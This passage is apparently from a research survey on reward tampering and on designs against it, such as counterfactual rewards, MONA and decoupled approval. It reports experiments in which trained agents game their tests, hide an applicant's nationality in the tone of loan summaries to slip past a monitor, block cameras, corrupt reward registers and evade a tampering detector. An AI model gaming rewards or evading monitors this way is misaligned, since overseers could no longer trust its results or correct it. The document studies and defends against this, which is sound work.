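In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, Everitt and colleagues use a safe policy that goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has already learned how the user changes the settings can predict that, under this policy, the settings would end up rewarding diamonds. In the ten-step version, it scores the three routes at 8, 6 and 5, takes the direct route and delivers the diamond. It would do the same if the user stood elsewhere, because it doesn't need to hear from her.

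A direct learner, which pursues the intended reward and uses her corrections as evidence of it, needs to hear from her. If it thinks she is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, it scores the routes at 8, 0 and 0. Unlike the TI-ignoring agent, it would make a detour to reach her.

The counterfactual agent's success depends on the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy were to stand still at the start, which sounds safer. Under that policy, the user would never correct the settings, so the counterfactual reward function would reward rocks. The agent would walk past the user and she would correct the actual settings, but the agent would still deliver the rock. Everitt and colleagues note more generally that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if the update would not have happened under the safe policy.

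This is a serious problem because people often correct an agent in response to something it did. A cleaning robot might ruin a wooden table with bleach, and its owner might then forbid bleach. If the safe policy keeps the robot in its dock, she never has a reason to forbid bleach. The safe policy has to give her enough to react to without steering her reaction, and no formula determines how much is enough.

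Everitt and colleagues suggest a fallback in case counterfactual learning causes trouble. The agent can be TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process, so that it has no reason to resist them. The user can then replace the process with one that always returns the current settings.

The agent also has to estimate what would have happened under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues argue that it can learn this if the user's process for updating the reward function is stable and works the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. This is an advantage over direct learning, where the designer has to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward. Their sample algorithm still has part of that problem, because it starts from a prior over intended reward functions, infers which one the user probably has, and simulates how she would have updated the agent's reward function under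 the safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that designers may also have to define the terms the process refers to, such as what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

### False information about the world

An agent with a fixed reward function can still give it false information. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a third grid. The agent sees only four squares, and the reward function rewards the agent for the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to the camera lens, and another adds a fake rock. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and then goes to look at the goal area.

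A *history-based* reward function can use all the agent's past actions and observations, so it can withhold reward from an agent that stepped on the tile. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward the agent for following that policy. In the grid, it gives reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops. But a designer who knew the right policy could usually program it directly more easily. A useful history-based function has to reward success however the agent achieves it, which is hard if the agent can alter the function's inputs. The function also can't penalize an agent that has already replaced it, so one of the other designs has to protect it.

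A *belief-based* reward function, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, computes reward from the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. The agent needs an accurate estimate to predict what it will observe. In the grid, trying to add a fifth fake object clears the view, so the agent has to keep track of the real diamond to predict well. Taping up fake diamonds changes what the agent sees but not where it believes the real diamond is, so its reward doesn't change.

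For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and represents this as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behavior. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to prevent changes to its predictive model, while a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to. If the reward function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can also raise its reward by coming to hold those beliefs.

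Opryshko and colleagues found a related problem in a grid where the agent waters tomatoes and a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. MCVL avoided the bucket only when they gave it a world model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. The test supports judging outcomes by accurate beliefs, but it does not show whether an agent would learn such beliefs by itself.

### Ignoring effects that run through a person

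Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat both fixed-reward designs as cases of one method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. A reward program or a person's political beliefs can be delicate. In their method, the agent maximizes only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

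To compute this objective, the designer scores each action as if the delicate part had a default value. The designer can keep the reward settings at their current value, which gives current-reward-function optimization, or use the value they would have had under a safe policy, which gives the counterfactual reward. The default can also come from a rule for how the delicate part tends to change by itself.

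In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push her into the river. An ordinary agent pushes her and takes the short way. An agent whose objective holds her position fixed gains nothing by pushing her, so it takes the long way. If she falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way, because it now plans from a state in which the path is clear.

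The objective removes the agent's reason to push her, but it would not penalize the agent for accidentally knocking someone into the river while hurrying along the long way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that side effects the agent has no incentive to cause are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that reward programs and political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that stability is hard to prove.

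In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated recommenders for ten types of users and ten types of articles, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Copies of the best-scoring recommenders periodically replaced the worst, which favored recommenders that made users more predictable. The researchers then scored the recommenders using either the users' original preferences or the preferences they would have had after random recommendations. This reduced preference drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Some drift remained, and even completely random recommendations caused some.

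The simulation also made the calculation possible. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. In the real world, a designer would also have to draw the right causal diagram, measure things like beliefs, and decide which parts of the world count as delicate.

*MONA* (2025), which Farquhar also led, trains the agent on the immediate result of each action and on approval of that action, with no credit for later rewards. This avoids estimating what would have happened to the delicate parts of the world. The paper's main theorem is that the agent can have an incentive to control the state and rewards at the current step, but not those at any later step (see "Approval of single steps").

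## Approval of single steps

Another design keeps the person's approval as the agent's target but gives the agent no reason to raise the approval it will get later. The agent takes whichever action she would approve of most now, and she considers the action's later consequences when judging it.

Paul Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent* in 2014. As Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes it, the agent picks the action that its human operator would rate highest "upon reflection". In a goal-directed design, someone instead has to write a utility function that scores outcomes, and the agent works out how to bring about the best one.

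### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Christiano preferred his design partly because it makes the overseer's job easier. She would have to judge any future a very capable agent might bring about if she scored its outcomes, but she needs to know much less to rate a weak agent's next action. Developers can then improve the agent and the overseer together.

He also expected mistakes to do less damage. If an overseer rates proposals carelessly, the agent does careless work and someone notices, whereas an agent with a wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who would correct it. An approval-directed agent will also change its own design, or even accept a new overseer, if the present overseer would approve. These advantages are smaller when the alternative is an assistant that treats feedback as evidence, because that assistant also learns from corrections as long as its model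 of the human is good.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse under it, and that its overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If she instead rates a fatal crossing −1,000, a safe one 1 and waiting 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the agent waits.

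"Upon reflection" is also hard to define. Someone who thought about a question for an extremely long time might end up with different priorities, so Christiano suggested something closer to what the overseer would say after thinking at her desk for a few hours.

### The overseer's foresight replaces the agent's

An agent that maximizes only its next rating can still complete long tasks if the ratings account for the future. Uesato and colleagues rely on this when they set the discount factor to zero. Their proofs assume that the user knows the environment well enough that the action she approves of most also has the best long-run result.

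In *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a team at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method. At each step, the two kinds of agent maximize

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected sum of later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

The overseer's approval is her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She must make this estimate without checking what the action leads to.

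Suppose an assistant works in two steps. In the first, it can either do useful work, which the overseer rates 8, or replace the rating form with one that adds 10 to every later score. She rates the replacement 6 because she can't see what it is for. The second step earns 8, plus the 10 if the assistant changed the form. An ordinary agent maximizes the total score, so it compares 8 + 8 = 16 with 6 + 18 = 24 and changes the form. A myopic agent maximizes only the current step's score, so it compares 8 with 6 and does the work. To prevent the tampering, the overseer only has to rate it lower than the useful work, even if she doesn't recognize it as tampering.

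If the new form took effect at once, the 10 extra points would outweigh the 2 points of lost approval, and the myopic agent would change the form too. Setting the discount factor to zero does not prevent tampering that increases the agent's reward within the same step. Uesato and colleagues measured how often myopic approval agents tamper in practice, and they remove the incentive for such tampering by collecting feedback on an action other than the one taken (see "Decoupled approval").

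The same reasoning applies to the assistant that had to choose between plan A and plan B. It receives its reward after the user answers, so a myopic version gets no credit for asking the leading question, and only her rating of the question itself matters. If she rates each question by the value she expects to receive, the neutral one gets 7.2 and the leading one 4.9. The assistant can still gain by wording a leading question so that she mistakes it for a neutral one.

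The DeepMind team calls a hack *multi-step* if at least two of its steps are necessary and none is enough alone. Flattering a user within one reply is a *single-step* hack, which *MONA* does nothing to prevent. The team still considers MONA progress because it expects single-step hacks to be less dangerous and easier to detect. One action offers fewer ways to undermine an evaluation than a long series, and a series can lead to situations that people have never seen, where their judgment is least reliable. Developers can also choose steps small enough to limit the harm each can do. This practical argument fails if a single step can do serious damage.

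### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards for each step. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the reward for the second.

In the first environment, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent repeated one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the agents' own tests, but higher on good tests that the researchers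 had held back.

Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, questioned this result in an interview with David Lindner, one of the team. Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests are correct, so a myopic agent should earn as much reward for them as for thorough ones. Lindner replied that the rating model probably also favored thorough tests somewhat, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a reward for correctness alone. Myopia removed the incentive to write easy tests, but a slight preference in the ratings probably led the agent to write thorough ones.

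The MONA agent also sometimes hacked within the second step by writing code that listed each test input and its expected output. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

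The ordinary agent beat that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score was about 0.4 and did not change with the switch.

One run suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. The researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

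The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. The researchers based the approval on the long-run value of each action under a policy that already did the task as intended. With that approval, a fully myopic agent pushed in one box, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. MONA also trained an agent that started out always blocking the camera to stop, so it can work even after an agent has discovered the hack.

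The team left a fourth environment out of its main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of signaling their limits but ended up bidding competitively under both methods. The three successes therefore come from environments where ordinary training produced a hack, and they don't indicate how often ordinary training would do so elsewhere.

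### Replacing the ideal overseer

The Camera Dropbox overseer already knew the right answer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried a less informed overseer built from two simple classifiers. One predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behavior, the other predicted whether it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference between their predictions.

| Agent in Camera Dropbox | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
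|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with the ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from result files that the DeepMind team had released, so they are not an independent rerun. The last row is hard to interpret because Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setup once. As he notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might have produced competent agents or agents that hack.

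### Approval that depends on outcomes

The protection weakens if the approval reflects what the action leads to. In the loan environment, the DeepMind team tried approving each summary according to the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The agent in training learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again, even though the agent couldn't coordinate with its own later self.

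A forecast can cause the same trouble as an observed result. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how much reward a loan summary will lead to. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward, without mentioning how the agent would get it. The overseer would then approve a hack she doesn't understand. In the plan A example, a forecast of the assistant's payment favors the leading question, 9.8 to 8, while a forecast of the user's benefit favors the neutral one.

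In 2020, Richard Ngo, one of Uesato's coauthors, raised a related objection to myopic training, which Filan restated. In the example, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines how the book will turn out. If she pictures a book she would like, without realizing she would like it because it had fooled her, she approves of the first paragraph. Her approval then rewards the first step of a long deception, even though the system optimizes one step at a time.

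Lindner accepted that the best policy under myopic training could include such behavior, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the first step of a hack usually looks odd to a person. Filan and Lindner agreed that the method fails when the overseer foresees the high score but not how the agent would get it. If she doesn't foresee the score, she has no reason to approve the first step. If she foresees both, she disapproves.

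Lindner could not think of a natural case apart from prediction markets. Filan suggested an agent that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue a target. The overseer can tell that the target will probably be met, but not how. People often delegate to organizations like this, so the case doesn't seem far-fetched.

The guarantee also covers only what training rewards. A model might already have long-term goals from elsewhere and choose an action now that commits its later steps to those goals. *MONA* acknowledges this as a reasonable concern. Training would give the model no extra reward for such a plan, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

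### Can the agent outdo its overseer?

The main objection to training on approval of single steps is that the agent can do no better than its overseer can foresee. An approval-directed chess program plays the move its overseer thinks best, which may not be the best move.

This limit still allows the agent to outperform its overseer. Suppose that the overseer rates an action by the reward it earns plus the reward she would earn if she took over afterward. The DeepMind team proves that an agent that always takes the highest-rated action does at least as well as she would. For example, suppose a task has two stages, and at each stage she habitually uses a method worth 3, although another method is worth 5. Working alone, she earns 6, and so does an agent that imitates her. The myopic agent compares 5 + 3 with 3 + 3 at the first stage and 5 with 3 at the second, so it picks the better method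 both times and earns 10.

A third option at the first stage could earn nothing immediately but make possible a second-stage method worth 20 that the overseer would never use. She would continue with her usual method, so she rates the option 0 + 3 = 3, and the agent doesn't choose it. This loses a brilliant result if the 20 is real, but protects her if it comes from a corrupted score. Her rating is the same in both cases.

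The team's example of such a loss is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and recognized its brilliance after the game. The team thinks MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Lee thought hard about the move, and commentators called it unusual but didn't dismiss it. Other surprising moves by Go programs make sense after looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts 200. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments to see how far it could surpass her. That experiment would measure the loss much better than arguing about one move.

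Lindner replies that judging an idea is easier than inventing one. He often recognizes that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself. The DeepMind team therefore prefers an overseer who estimates how useful an action is if the agent carries on, rather than asking how she would finish the task herself. Lindner expects an agent trained this way to become much better at research than its overseer, and better still if the overseer is a team of experts. He doesn't claim that it would match an agent trained on a correct reward for final results.

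AI systems could also help the overseer. A commenter on the team's blog post proposed that two AI debaters argue over which of two possible next steps is better, and that a human decide. She would count a leap she can't follow as worse than several steps she can. Another model would learn to imitate her decisions and supply the approval during training. The commenter conceded that a sufficiently intelligent agent might confuse her so thoroughly that her ratings no longer tracked the task, but thought it would be easier to fool her about the result of weeks of work than about one step. The commenter reported no experiment. The proposal also rewards the debaters for persuading her, so it brings back the incentive to influence her judgment in another part of the system.

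Larger steps would let the agent find more for itself. Another commenter suggested grouping about 100 small actions into one step for an agent that operates a computer, and letting the overseer see the immediate result. But the agent can plan everything it does within a step as a whole, so enlarging the step turns some multi-step hacks into single-step ones.

The Camera Dropbox experiments show this tradeoff. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well, and agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. When blocking the camera took three boxes instead of one, the agent could plan further ahead before it started to hack. The researchers knew how many moves the hack required, but a developer usually won't and would have to guess how large a step is safe.

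## Decoupled approval

An agent that maximizes only its next rating gains nothing by preparing to tamper later, but it still gains from any action that inflates that rating. Uesato and colleagues remove this gain by having a person rate one action while the agent takes another. The agent samples both actions independently from its policy and learns only from the rating. If the action it takes inflates the rating, the agent credits the increase to the action the person rated, which may be different.

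### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

The analysis uses a model that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues introduced in *REALab* (2020), the *corrupt feedback Markov decision process*. It has states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function that describes the task the user has in mind. The agent never observes this reward. At each step it gets feedback instead:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k, such as a question about how good some action would be.
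2. The user has a true answer to the query, δ(s, k).
3. The action moves the world to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where the *corruption function* c describes how the new state distorts the answer.

For a personal assistant, the state includes the user's state of mind, and c covers the difference between the preferences she reports and the ones she would have had without manipulation. The designer chooses what kind of feedback to collect, but the world determines c. A designer who treats approval as an ordinary reward always asks about the action the agent just took, so k = a. The action then affects the score both because she is judging it and because it changes the state that distorts her judgment.

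Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that no algorithm can cope with every possible corruption function c. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a second world where each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, but the corruption function makes the agent's observations the same as in the first. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. Their example is a household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. If it bakes cakes instead, it can't rule out that the cake reward is the false one.

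Treating the observed reward as evidence does not solve the problem, even if the agent knows that at most two states are corrupt. Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent settles in the state that looks best given its prior beliefs, say the one showing 1. But the agent would see the same rewards if that state were really worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 were worth 1. In that case it loses 0.9 at every step and never finds out. This is a worst case, and the agent still does as well as any agent could on average over the worlds it considers possible, weighted by its own beliefs.

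### Checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent therefore has no other evidence against which to check a "self-aggrandising" state, meaning a corrupt state that inflates its own reward. They call feedback *decoupled* if it lets the agent observe the reward of a state other than the one it is in.

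Decoupling makes the true reward learnable if corruption is limited. Suppose at most q states distort the observations an agent makes in them. The agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state it knows to be safe, or from more than 2q states, because the correct reports then outnumber the corrupt ones. For example, if at most one room in a house is corrupt, a robot can ask about the shower in three rooms and believe the majority. If an agent treats feedback as evidence and learns this way, its average loss per step tends to zero.

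The condition bears on assistance games. Everitt and colleagues report that researchers disagreed about whether the assistant in such a game is vulnerable to corrupt feedback. Some argued that it isn't, because it uses what it perceives only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt it. Others argued that it is as vulnerable as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. In the paper's counterexample, the assistant can learn about the human's wishes from her action in only one state, and it may be misperceiving her there. Either she wants to be in that state or the assistant's perception of her is faulty, and both explanations predict the same observations. If the assistant considers faulty perception less likely, it stays there permanently and serves her badly, even though it has not tried to corrupt anything. The example is more contrived than the corresponding one for ordinary reinforcement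 learning, so Everitt and colleagues think these assistants may be less vulnerable.

For agents that have no way to get a second view, the paper suggests choosing at random among all states whose observed reward is high enough, instead of going to the one with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state it likes, then it loses at most about 0.06 in reward per step.

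Uesato and colleagues decouple less completely. The person rates an action in the agent's current state, not in a randomly chosen one, so her ratings concern situations the agent meets. The researchers compare their method with an agent that describes each action to a supervisor and gets a rating before acting. Such an agent can't influence an action's rating by taking the action, but the supervisor has to keep up with every step. With decoupling, the supervisor can rate queries later.

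### The algorithm and why the bonus cancels

The first of their two algorithms, decoupled approval policy gradients, changes one line of a standard method. A policy gradient algorithm adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π so that actions with higher scores become more probable. At each step, the decoupled version works as follows:

1. In state s, draw an action a from the policy. Then draw a query k from the same policy, independently.
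2. Take action a, which leads to state s′.
3. Record the person's approval of k, including any corruption.
4. Add α × (recorded score) × ∇ log π(k | s) to θ.

The factor ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more probable, and α sets the size of the change. Setting k = a gives the ordinary algorithm.

The guarantee requires a restriction on c. Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds an offset that depends on the new state but not on the query, as when the agent presses a button that adds points to its score. The recorded score is then δ(s, k) + c(s′), and the expected update has two parts:

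E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) × ∇ log π(k | s)]

The action a influences s′ and therefore the offset c(s′), but k does not. Since a and k are independent, the second part equals E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]. The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. Only the first part remains, which is the update the agent would have received with uncorrupted approval.

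Suppose a helpful action has a true approval of 1 and a tampering action has a true approval of 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever score the system records. The recorded scores are:

| The person rates | The agent helps | The agent tampers | Average if it tampers half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Tampering | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

With ordinary approval, the supervisor always rates what the agent just did, so helping scores 1, tampering scores 5 and the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, if the agent tampers with probability p, the average scores are 1 + 5p for helping and 5p for tampering, so the true gap of 1 is preserved for every p. At p = 0.5, for example, the averages are 3.5 and 2.5. Raising the tampering bonus from 5 to 5,000 wouldn't change the gap either, whereas with ordinary approval any bonus above 1 is enough to mislead the agent in this example.

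A single update can still push the agent toward tampering. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of helping and starts at even odds, so the four cases in the table are equally likely. The two cases in which she rates helping raise the parameter by 0.5α and 3α, and the two in which she rates tampering change it by 0 and −2.5α. The average change is 0.25α, which favors helping, compared with −α under ordinary approval. The guarantee applies only to the average update, so an agent facing a large bonus may need many ratings before the errors cancel.

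The person doesn't have to recognize tampering, only to rate it lower than the helpful action. Uesato and colleagues call such an evaluator tampering-agnostic.

The additive assumption is stricter than this example needs. Suppose tampering replaces every rating with 10. The average rating is then (1 − p) + 10p for helping and 10p for tampering, a gap of 1 − p. The agent still learns to help, but it learns more slowly the more often it tampers, and it learns nothing if it always tampers.

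### Tampering that raises only its own score

Decoupling can fail when the corruption depends on the query. Suppose tampering adds 5 to the rating only when the person is rating tampering. Helping then always scores 1. Tampering scores 0 when the agent helps and 5 when it tampers, so it averages 5p, where p is the probability that the agent tampers. Tampering therefore has a higher average score than helping once p is above 0.2.

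The result now depends on how often the agent tampers at the start. If it tampers 10% of the time, the expected bonus from tampering is 0.5, which is less than the true gap of 1, so the agent learns to tamper less and the expected bonus keeps shrinking. If it starts at 30%, the expected bonus is 1.5, and the agent tampers more until it does so almost all the time. The threshold is the true gap divided by the bonus, so raising the bonus to 50 lowers the threshold from 20% to 2%. Ordinary approval does worse, because tampering scores 5 and wins at any starting point.

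Persuasion can easily work like this. An assistant that shows its user glowing articles about one travel company may raise her rating of booking with that company without changing her other ratings. Uesato and colleagues call these self-aggrandizing actions and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the guarantee would hold with high probability if such actions stayed rare enough throughout training, but leave this to future work.

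### The correction that Q-learning needs

The second algorithm applies decoupling to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. Drawing k separately from a is not enough here, because the policy changes during training. When the policy favors tampering, the agent tampers more and asks about tampering more, so questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated scores.

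Return to the case where tampering adds 5 to every rating. Suppose the agent tampers with probability 0.9 for 100 steps, then with probability 0.1 for another 100:

| | Ratings of helping | Ratings of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 steps | 10, averaging 5.5 | 90, averaging 4.5 |
| Next 100 steps | 90, averaging 1.5 | 10, averaging 0.5 |
| Average over all ratings | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Average with each rating weighted by 1/probability of the query | 3.5 | 2.5 |

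Helping scores 1 point higher than tampering in each period, but tampering scores higher overall because most of its ratings come from the period with more corruption. *Importance sampling* corrects this by weighting each rating in inverse proportion to the probability of the query. Both periods then count equally for both actions, which restores the gap of 1. The policy gradient algorithm needs no such correction because ∇ log π(k | s) already divides by the probability of k.

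Uesato and colleagues tested this in a process with two actions, where the corrupting action added 10 to the score. They ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates and counted a run as a success if the method preferred the intended action on more than 80% of steps. Decoupled Q-learning succeeded in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% without it, while ordinary Q-learning never succeeded. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in 95% of runs and failed when the starting point was so bad that the agent explored too little to learn.

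Causal influence diagrams can miss incentives that arise from learning, as the uncorrected algorithm shows. On any single step, the query doesn't influence the corruption, so a diagram of that step contains no path by which asking about tampering could be rewarded. The incentive to ask arises because past versions of the policy influenced both the queries and the corruption. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyze the updates an algorithm makes, without assuming that it maximizes a known objective.

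### Registers that the agent can throw

In an ordinary simulation, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a three-dimensional environment without such a channel. All feedback passes through *registers*, physical objects in the same room as the agent. The main kind consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis is the stored number. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts that reading and all later ones.

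In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number in the register ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

The approval came from a neural network, not from people. The network had already learned the task with secure rewards. It scored each action by comparing its estimated long-run value with the average for all actions, and ignored what the action did to the registers.

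| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

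The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around, and ignored the apples. The ordinary approval agents collected apples until their route took them close to a register, then picked it up or threw it. One would expect this from agents that don't plan ahead to tamper but do so when they get the chance. The agent trained on secure rewards had nothing to gain from the registers, so its 6% measures accidental disturbance. Decoupled policy gradients reduced the rate to that level.

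Most of the drop from 78% comes with the switch to ordinary approval. That switch changes two things at once, since approval agents optimize one step at a time and also learn from an expert's judgment of every action. Ordinary and decoupled approval differ only in the choice of query, so comparing them is cleaner. Decoupling gives a further reduction of 14 percentage points for Q-learning and 12 for policy gradients.

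Each figure averages two training runs with different random seeds, or three for standard reinforcement learning. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agents, where they varied by 20. Returns varied by less than 1. The reductions in tampering are larger than this variation, but two runs is a small sample. The difference in return between the two policy gradient agents, 13.4 and 13.7, is too small to be meaningful.

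In a second task, the approving network had learned to avoid tampering, and every approval agent tampered in at most 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. When the approver instead ignored tampering, both it and the agents that learned from it often disturbed the registers. Decoupling stops the agent from benefiting from corrupted ratings, but it doesn't remove bad behavior that the approver endorses.

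REALab also leaves out much of the tampering that would defeat decoupling. Kumar and colleagues note that moving the blocks can shift all later feedback by a constant or change the current reading, but can't permanently raise the score of particular actions. They call the platform a "valid but incomplete unit test", since an algorithm that tampers there is a serious concern in real use, but one that doesn't may still tamper elsewhere.

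### The detector that stopped working

Uesato and colleagues also tried penalizing tampering. They trained a neural network to recognize it from labeled examples, subtracted a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 0.5. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen in training. When they added the penalty to the agent with secure rewards, tampering fell from 6% to 2%.

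An agent that trained against the detector with corruptible feedback eventually found a way around it. It spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, whereas the standard agent moved one block to where it wanted it. In 46% of episodes, the new agent tampered without ending the episode. Overall it tampered in 84% of episodes and earned a return of 1.2, no better than the standard agent without a detector. The earlier test on the unseen agent measured how well the detector recognized tampering by an agent that wasn't trying to avoid detection.

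*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small language model. In its experiments, a monitor could recognize only some ways of gaming the reward. When the researchers penalized the detected cases or filtered them out of training, the model still gamed the reward, almost exclusively in ways the monitor missed. The paper's own method concentrates the unwanted behavior in a removable part of the network, which the researchers then delete.

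### What the person has to judge

Decoupled approval requires less knowledge about corruption than treating feedback as evidence, which depends on the agent's model of the human. In the example, suppose an agent that treats feedback as evidence observes scores of 1 for helping and 5 for tampering, and believes that tampering adds 3 to the score. It concludes that tampering is worth 2 and chooses it. If it knew that tampering adds 5, it would choose helping. The decoupled agent chooses helping without estimating how much tampering adds.

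A drawback of decoupled approval is that it requires the user's approval to be accurate. An agent that treats feedback as evidence can allow for the user's mistakes, while a decoupled agent learns them as faithfully as it learns her good judgments.

Decoupling also makes accurate approval harder to give, because the person often has to imagine the result of an action the agent never took, whereas with ordinary approval she can watch what an action does before rating it. Uesato and colleagues suggest defining the agent's actions as ones people find natural to judge, such as where a robot should go, rather than as motor commands.

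Approval should also reflect how the agent will actually continue. In the experiments, the approver scored actions as if an expert would take over afterward. If a shortcut along a cliff is excellent for an expert, these scores would encourage the agent to take it even if the agent often slips. Ideally, the ratings would change as the agent improves, though people may find it unnatural to rate this way.

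Decoupled approval requires a lot of feedback. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues note that other approval-based methods learned the video game Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so better algorithms may reduce the amount needed.

The case for decoupling is stronger when each action does more. If an action is an instruction to a lower-level system, a single action can start a long series of steps that ends in tampering, and myopic optimization alone doesn't prevent this.

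### Applying the idea to language models

Sampling two actions from a language model is easy, so a coding agent could run one command while a person rates another the model proposed in the same situation. If the command it ran altered the rating software, the change would affect the rating of the other command. *MONA* brought myopic approval to language models, but its overseer rates the step the model takes.

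Other recent work uses the word "decoupled" differently. In *DeepInnovator* (2026), one model gives a research agent written advice and another decides whether the idea has improved, so the agent can't earn reward by imitating the advice. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) runs its grading program in a separate container that the agent can't modify. Both arrangements protect the scoring process but still score the work the agent submits.

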